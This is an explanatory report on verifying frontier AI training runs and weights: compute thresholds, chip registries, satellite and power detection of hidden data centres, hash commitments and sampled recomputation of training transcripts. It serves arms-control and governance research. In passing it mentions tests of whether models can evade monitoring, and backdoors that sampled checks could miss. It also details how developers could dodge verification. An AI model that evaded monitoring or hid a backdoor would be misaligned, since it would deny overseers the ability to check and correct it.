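# Verification of Frontier AI Training and Model Weights: The State of the Tools and the Requirements of an Audit Protocol

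## What does it mean to verify a training run or a set of weights?

In AI governance, verification means checking another party's claims about its AI development without having to trust that party. A company might claim that its newest model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, or a government might claim that nobody on its territory is training a large model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds the condition that the check must not compromise the security of the AI system or its owner's proprietary information. That condition causes much of the difficulty, because a developer could settle many questions by handing over everything it has, but no developer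 wants to do that.

The field takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party.

### What there is to check

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code for using them. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, usually on thousands of chips at once, to improve the model's outputs.

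In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Developers also make smaller adjustments, known as fine-tuning. During training they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a usable model, and anyone who has one can continue training it.

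Inference means running a model to get outputs without changing its weights. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce attempts before they can be scored, so many of the chips in a reinforcement learning run are doing inference.

With these pieces in place, the claims that a verifier may need to check are roughly these:

- How much computing a run used. Rules on AI increasingly take this as their main criterion, yet enforcement rests on self-reporting, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out.
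- Which data and code went into the run. An agreement might forbid certain biological sequence data, for example, or prescribe a particular training method.
- Whether a set of chips is training a model or only running one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips do nothing but inference, which could support a halt to all training, from checks that training stays within agreed limits. Lui thinks the limits are arguably harder to check, but they let some training go on.
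- Whether the model in use is the one that passed the required tests. This covers models that a company uses only internally, a case that appears in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a hardware firm that is building pilot verification equipment.
- Whether copies of the weights exist anywhere else.

Proposals for slowing AI development keep adding to this list. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that third-party auditors confirm how companies divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Anthropic has already published figures of this sort about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to give outside evaluators the access they need to check them.

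### How big is a large run?

The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a US framework that the government has since withdrawn.

Such numbers mean little until one turns them into equipment. Take a chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, a plausible working speed for an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a yardstick. Then:

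10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that, or about 2,900 chips for 100 days. The smaller run is near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

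Most verification proposals start from the chips, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little physical trace, while chips in the numbers needed for frontier training require buildings, power and cooling. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing hardware suited to verification because frontier developers cannot do without it, outsiders can detect and count it, and few companies make it.

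Two recent facts, one about chip supply and one about training efficiency, weaken the picture somewhat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, another type of AI chip, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Our 29,000 chips would be about 1.5% of that one supplier's shipments for the quarter. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss most of a leading company's models for the year, however well anyone verified it.

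Someone who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most computing they could have done, but cannot tell from those figures what the chips actually computed or for which model.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Most schemes begin with the prover declaring, preferably in a form that protects its secrets, which chips it has and what it did with them. The verifier must then establish that the declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions.

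| Question for the verifier | Kind of check | A violation it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Correctness | A company reports one dataset and trains on another |
| Does the declared work obey the rules? | Compliance | A company openly declares data that the rules forbid |
| Did the declared chips do anything else? | Completeness | A known data centre runs a secret training job |
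| Do other chips exist? | Completeness | A state operates a hidden data centre |

A violator needs only one way to avoid detection. Suppose a verifier would catch a false report 99% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A sensible violator would build the data centre, so the whole arrangement would have about a 20% chance of catching the violation. (These percentages are invented, but the reasoning comes from Baker and colleagues.) Small violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the limit in the rule.

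The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, used to start from a state's initial report and verify that it was correct. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, which showed that inspectors also needed to check whether such reports were complete. According to the US Department of Energy, the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards agreements should be designed to verify both correctness and completeness. According to an IAEA account, inspectors cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

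A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to offer evidence about everything it might be hiding. Harack and colleagues think this is somewhat easier for computing because it is finite, so the more of it a prover accounts for, the less remains for anything secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same idea to clearing a group of chips of involvement in a large training run. A prover can show either that the chips are incapable of taking part or that enough of their hours went to something else.

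That works for chips the verifier knows about. But Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, so even perfect accounts from all five would probably leave most of it unexplained.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Completeness is harder still for weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A copy can be kept in a desk drawer, even though training the model may have taken tens of thousands of chips. No search could cover every drive in a country, so a search cannot prove that no copy exists. Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to show credibly that data of any kind has not been copied, and this applies to weights too.

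A verifier might instead limit how much data can leave a site. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes sending all of a data centre's traffic through equipment under the verifier's control. The prover must then show that randomly chosen outputs are what a permitted computation would have produced. Any information that the permitted computation cannot explain could be smuggled data. A two-terabyte file (1.6 × 10^13 bits) would take about four and a half hours to send over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, but about 185 days if only one megabit per second were unexplained. This method does not cover copies made before the equipment was installed, or a drive that an employee carries out.

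### What a hash commitment proves

Anyone with access to a file of weights can easily check whether it has changed by comparing its cryptographic hash with an earlier one. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short string, often of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a single bit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string.

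Suppose a developer files the hash of its weights with a regulator on the day that outside testers examine the model. The regulator learns nothing about the weights from the hash. Six months later, an inspector applies the same hash function to the file in the company's data centre. If the hashes match, the file is identical to the one the developer committed to. If the testers also confirmed the hash at the time, it is the file they tested. People call the filed hash a hash commitment because the developer can no longer swap in another file unnoticed.

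The hash match does not show where the weights came from. Stolen weights and weights from a forbidden training run can be hashed like any others, so tying a file to its origin takes other methods, chiefly recomputation, in which the verifier repeats samples of the training. The match also does not show how the model behaves, how many copies exist (all copies share one hash), or whether nearby chips are running the model.

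A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because developers change weights for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning a model or quantizing it (storing each weight less precisely to save memory). *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hashing a model's components separately, so that only the modified ones need a new check after an update. This helps when fine-tuning changes a small part of the model, but much less with quantization, which can alter nearly every number in the file.

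Exact matching also fails when the verifier repeats a calculation, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the recorded data, and accepts recomputed results that agree within a tolerance. Someone has to decide how large a difference rounding alone can cause, and anyone cheating will try to keep their discrepancies within that limit.

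Customers have less to work with, since they see only a model's answers. They can compare those answers statistically with answers from a reference copy. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports such a test, which needed an average of ten samples per prompt and detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, so it caught the typical distortion about three times in four. But the customer needs the reference weights, and the developer of a closed model does not release them.

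### Verification and evaluation

Writers on AI policy often use "verification" to mean testing what systems do, which is usually called evaluation. Taylor (2026), for example, calls for "consistent verification against safety benchmarks" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. An evaluation measures the model the tester is given, whereas verification has to establish which model that is, how it was made and whether there are others. Baker and colleagues observe that someone with a perfect set of tests could still be unable to run them confidentially, or be unaware of the hidden models that most needed testing.

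The two overlap when a rule says that a model must pass a test before release, because the verifier then has to confirm that the test ran on the right weights and that the developer reported the true result. Baker and colleagues give good reasons why testing the public product is not enough: some deployments are never public, a dishonest company may recognise the testers and serve them a different model, and behaviour alone does not reveal a model's training history. The verifier also cannot read safety directly off the weights. The UN board judges present techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything about a model to another party.

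### Companies and rival states

How good a check must be depends on who might be cheating. A regulator checking a company in its own jurisdiction can demand documents and impose fines, and the company's employees can report what they know to the same government. A state checking a rival has none of these advantages. The rival controls the buildings, the police and perhaps the supply of chips, and its intelligence service can help it hide violations. Harack and colleagues plan for an opponent who follows the rules only where breaking them might be detected.

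Confidential computing illustrates the difference. This feature of recent AI chips lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers it probably good enough for commercial models, citing a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For use between rivals, the UN board wants hardware that detects tampering and joint audits to look for secret backdoors.

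Rivals may need finer evidence as well. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to rule out covert development, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. More detailed evidence also exposes more about the prover. An inspector who counts warheads at a base also learns where the base is weak, and a full record of what a country's AI chips are doing could be just as revealing. Verifiers have secrets to protect too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions in advance can train a model to pass them.

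## Can undeclared AI computing be found?

An inspector can only examine chips that somebody has declared or discovered. Finding undeclared chips is mostly conventional investigation, such as following shipments, counting equipment, studying photographs and talking to people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by how much cooperation each one needs.

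A state can use five of the ten detection methods without anyone's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three more require the suspected state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two would require manufacturers to build chips that report their location or activity.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, try to determine how small a data centre such methods could find. They divide the enforcement of an agreement into three jobs: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They sort the policies in eight published proposals by job and conclude that the first job gets most of the attention. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as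 violations come to need less computing.

### Following new chips from the factory

New AI chips are comparatively easy to track because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step used for frontier AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

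A chip registry would open an entry for each chip at the factory and update it through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, the authorities would also refuse transfers outside the scheme by default and halt production at any factory they cannot track. Inspectors would then compare the entries with the chips they find. If the registry listed 20,000 chips at a site and inspectors counted 18,000, the owner would have to account for the other 2,000.

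The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, published one of the more detailed schemes in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of that work recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, if the host lets them in. Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but they first need better protection against tampering.

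In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses, including a complete inventory of the nuclear material at a site. Krawec rates the AI version, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, as having low feasibility at present because no international body has the power to demand it. A public database of company announcements, patents, news and shipping information gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The database would have gaps, partly because companies would not announce computing they wanted to hide.

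Registering only the leading AI companies would leave out too much computing. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025.

A new registry would also have to account for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

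Most of that million probably sit in ordinary server rooms whose owners have never had a reason to publicise them. Still, the number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. If they were all H100s, they could complete more than thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP simultaneously in 100 days. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the chips.

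Customs and bank records can help find undeclared AI computing. If a country imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, some may be going to undeclared ones. Banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. These records work best for detecting large projects because they reveal bulk movements of equipment and money. They are less useful where buyers hide behind shell companies or a country makes its own chips.

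If a registry captured every new chip, the search for hidden ones would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began, which is a good argument for starting early. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers for ICML, the machine-learning conference, includes tracking both existing and newly made chips among the steps that would keep the option of regulating AI open.

### What shows from outside

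Analysts measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power. At about one kilowatt per chip, including supporting equipment, a site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. The building can be small, around 2,000 square metres, but a row of cooling towers beside it can reveal the site on a satellite image, because small buildings rarely have them. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

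At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At a hundredth, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The table also shows how much each site could compute in 100 days, assuming 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 100 days | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 | Very large power supply and cooling plant |
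| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | Cooling plant too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 | Like a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 | A container with air conditioning |

The best public evidence on satellite detection comes from a data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten examine. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Wasil and colleagues are also hopeful about infrared images, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask.

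All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

Satellites can photograph a site without permission from the country below. Aircraft and drones can capture details a few centimetres across, but a state can close its airspace to them, and their images still show only the outside of a building.

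Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. A utility can easily notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but identifying its source is harder because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some as large as 500 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre's load resembles that of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

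Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone, since it might obtain grid data through espionage, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the utility cooperates. A regulator can arrange that cooperation in its own country, but a state investigating a rival would probably have to rely on espionage.

### The trouble with compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines how small a site the verifier has to find. Satellite images should reveal the 29,000 H100s that could break a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, unless someone has hidden them well. The 2,900 that could break a limit of 10^25 FLOP in the same time draw only about 3 megawatts, and Clymer's classifier missed a site of that size. Detection from outside therefore becomes unreliable somewhere between the abandoned American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

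Leading models have taken less computing to train than many outsiders assumed. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan adds that many took considerably less. In early 2025, Anthropic had seemed to expect larger runs. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

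A rule set at 10^26 FLOP would miss most of this year's Claude models. It would also direct the search for secret sites towards clusters larger than a developer needs to produce one of them. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

The strongest models may still be above the threshold, however. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that better training methods have since cut the compute needed for an equally good model by a factor of three, to 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are about right, models of that quality are still just above the threshold. Another threefold improvement would lower the requirement to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could manage in 100 days, and a data centre of that size starts to blend in with other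 buildings.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, and some proposals already do so. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training above a specific limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit is in MIRI's draft agreement, which would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. About 290 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Satellites are unlikely to find a cluster that small, so a threshold that low has to rely on the registry and on people disclosing what they know.

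Lower thresholds also bring in more companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks argued that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, including startups. That seems plausible for any fixed threshold, because the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year. A 10^25 threshold will therefore cover more and more unimportant models over time, although raising it to 10^26 would miss important ones now.

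Some proposals would limit something other than computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that loss alone would make a poor limit. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Kaplan would rather combine such an index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination may well be a better way to decide which known models deserve attention, but it does not help find unknown ones, because testers need access to a model to measure it.

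A large run can also be split across more than one site. MIRI's summary of its workshop papers reports that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by spreading training across hardware too small to trigger monitoring. It recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware in response.

### Insiders, interviews and intelligence

Whistleblowers can report a site of any size if someone who knows about it is willing and able to talk, though smaller sites have fewer such people. The verifier needs only to provide a safe channel for reports and a reason to use it.

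*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) and Wasil and colleagues both point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Three whistleblowers received $83 million after their information about Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money led to a $415 million settlement.

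An employee who reports a secret government project risks worse than losing a job, and money may not make up for that. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined government could cut its staff off from outside contact, and propose regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. The treaty also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Governments might also hesitate to use a similar right in an AI agreement.

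Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared AI projects by intercepting communications, recruiting sources, and watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Nobody outside the agencies can say how small an AI project they would find. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace.

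Whistleblower protection is the measure a government could adopt soonest. MIRI describes it as easy to implement, with no technical research required, but changes made during drafting can weaken it. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to California's 2025 AI safety law narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections.

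### Why research is harder to check than a large run

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a limit on large training runs becomes less effective as research continues. Some proposals for a halt would therefore restrict that research too. Scher examines how to verify such a restriction but does not settle which research to forbid.

Undeclared experiments are hard to find because they can be very small. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At the working speed in the table, eight H100s do that much computing in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

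Several things help the verifier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to keep track of. If the research became a crime, most people would stop doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

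Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, and they vary widely in readiness:

- Eight are aimed at secret projects. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward to set up. International search warrants would need a body to issue them, and lie detectors are too unreliable to do more than suggest where to look.
- Twelve apply mainly to companies that have declared themselves. Several employees could sign regular statements that no forbidden research is going on, which is cheap but would not trouble a skilled cheat. Auditors could work on site full-time, as US nuclear regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could screen a company's code and pass on only suspected violations, though outsiders would need proof that all the code went through the screening.
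- Five concern what declared chips are doing, and these need the most technical development. Scher particularly values one of them, a review of the code for large training runs to look for new methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it could not then use a large monitored one to exploit the discovery.
- Three try to keep research-capable models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher includes them because they give other countries some reassurance, even though they are not strictly verification.

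Research is hard to judge even inside a cooperative company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to the company, but much of the sensitive evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning. If an experienced evaluator remains uncertain even with a company's cooperation, an inspector in a rival country should not expect to do better.

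It might be easier to measure the computing used for research than to judge the research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours each job uses and publish the share that went to improving capabilities. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They admit the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Someone still has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The method also covers only computing the company has declared.

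That leaves secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest part of the problem. Today a covert research project needs chips and rare human experts, and an expert can defect, talk to an inspector or be noticed missing from public life. If AI systems become able to do most of the research, the project will need only the chips, and few people may be left who could report it.

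## Can a developer prove how a set of weights was trained?

Suppose a developer declares that a training run used one dataset, left out another and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier knows which chips performed the run. Nobody can confirm the declaration by looking at the finished weights. But if the developer keeps the right records during training, someone else can repeat parts of the run and check whether the results agree.

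Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls a record of how a model was trained a training transcript. It contains the settings of the run, the data in the order the model trained on it, and checkpoints saved during the run. In a genuine transcript, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the calculation that produced each checkpoint from the one before.

The verifier could in principle repeat the whole training run, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Practical schemes therefore repeat only a sample of the training.

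### How the check works

1. Before training, the developer files hashes of the data, the code, the settings and the random seed. The seed is a number from which the computer generates all the "random" choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so fixing the seed fixes those choices too.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and files its hash. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, allows a single short string to stand for thousands of checkpoints. The developer can later show that any one of them belongs to the set.
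3. When all the hashes are in, the verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each segment, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and the data. The verifier confirms that they match the filed hashes and repeats the training steps on a machine it trusts.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the developer filed for the end of the segment.

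For the last step, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance between the repeated and the reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An honest segment scores close to 0. If the developer skipped the training and filed the same checkpoint twice, the segment scores exactly 1.

The verifier also has to confirm that each segment begins where the last one ended, and that the final checkpoint is the model under audit. Comparing the filed hashes is enough to confirm both. Without these checks, a developer could file an honest transcript for one model and submit another.

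In step 4, the data, code and weights have to go into the verifier's machine. To protect them, Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order" for rival states.

### From proving ownership to policing training

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) argues that a thief might have the final weights but would not have the checkpoints that led to them. The verifier examines the starting weights and then reruns the training segments in which the weights changed most, because joining two unrelated runs usually leaves a large jump.

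Proofs from early schemes of this kind could be forged, sometimes with less computation than honest training. A developer hiding a forbidden run from a regulator is also a harder opponent than a thief, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false one than it spent on the training.

Shavit's 2023 proposal ties transcripts to particular chips. Software built into each chip would, at random moments, save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later visit a sample of chips to read the hashes, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that matches each one. A secret run on a known chip would leave hashes that match no declared transcript.

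Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to catch any training run of about 10^25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability. If 10 million chips existed, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to check about 232,000. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the work if each were that fast. The scheme is only a design, and it depends on a complete register of chips and on logging software that a chip's owner cannot disable.

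Choi and colleagues proposed a defense against a forger's best method, which is to construct or reorder training examples so that they push the weights in a chosen direction. The developer must derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of one document then changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the data, so the forger cannot know in advance what the weights will be when the model trains on a given example.

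They also found a test for whether a model was trained on the data listed for a segment. Models briefly memorise their most recent training data, so a checkpoint predicts those documents unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. Checking 1% of the data this way took about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights) and on the published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion. The memorisation test detected a transcript that joined two separate runs, and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. It could not detect extra data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the verifier had no copy to test. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the weights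 moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in only a few segments would still go undetected, and so might a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

### How many segments does the verifier need to repeat?

Let f be the share of segments that are false. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k random choices are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. So:

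chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of repeats needed depends on the fraction of segments that are false, but hardly at all on the length of the run.

| False segments | Repeats for a 95% chance | Repeats for a 99% chance |
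|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three types of small network, each with at most about 500,000 parameters. Their simulated cheat stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the record. When 10% of a run is fabricated and 10 segments are repeated, the formula's upper limit on the share of cheats that pass is 35%. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network. When half of the run was fabricated, none passed.

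The worst result was 22 passes out of 45. In 21 of those passes, all 10 of the verifier's choices landed on genuine segments by chance. In the other, the verifier chose a false segment, but the cheat had honestly computed 35 of its 50 steps before stopping. The segment passed because it scored 0.58, below that network's tolerance of 0.65. The formula is based on the assumption that a false segment always fails when someone repeats it.

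It also requires the developer to commit to the whole run before learning any of the choices. If the verifier reveals them during training, a developer who sees the last one knows it can safely fake the rest of the run.

Repeating randomly chosen segments of a training run works well against a developer who cheats throughout, but poorly against one who needs to cheat only briefly. If a run has 10,000 segments and one of them contains forbidden data, repeating 300 at random gives a 3% chance of finding it. Choosing segments with suspiciously large weight changes should improve the odds, unless the developer has kept the change small.

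None of this helps with a training run that the developer never declared. A company that trains a second model in secret can hand over an accurate transcript of the first. The false share of that transcript, f in the formula, is then zero, and every segment the verifier repeats will pass. To find the second model, the verifier has to find the chips that trained it or, if it already knows about those chips, rely on logs like Shavit's.

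### The cost of keeping checkpoints

A hash takes up almost no space, but the developer must keep the checkpoint it was computed from until the verifier has chosen what to check. Continuing training exactly as before requires both the weights and the state of the optimiser, the rule that adjusts them, which includes running averages of earlier adjustments. A common setup uses about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 14 terabytes per checkpoint, seven times as much as the finished weights alone.

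Saving more checkpoints shortens the segments, so the verifier needs less computing to repeat them. With 1,000 checkpoints, the developer must store 14,000 terabytes, and repeating 300 segments means redoing 30% of the run. With 10,000 checkpoints, storage rises to 140,000 terabytes, or about 4,700 30-terabyte drives, but repeating 300 segments means redoing only 3% of the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, even 3% would occupy about 870 H100s for 100 days. A rich developer can afford the drives, but an inspectorate may find it harder to get the chips, which should preferably be the same type that the developer used.

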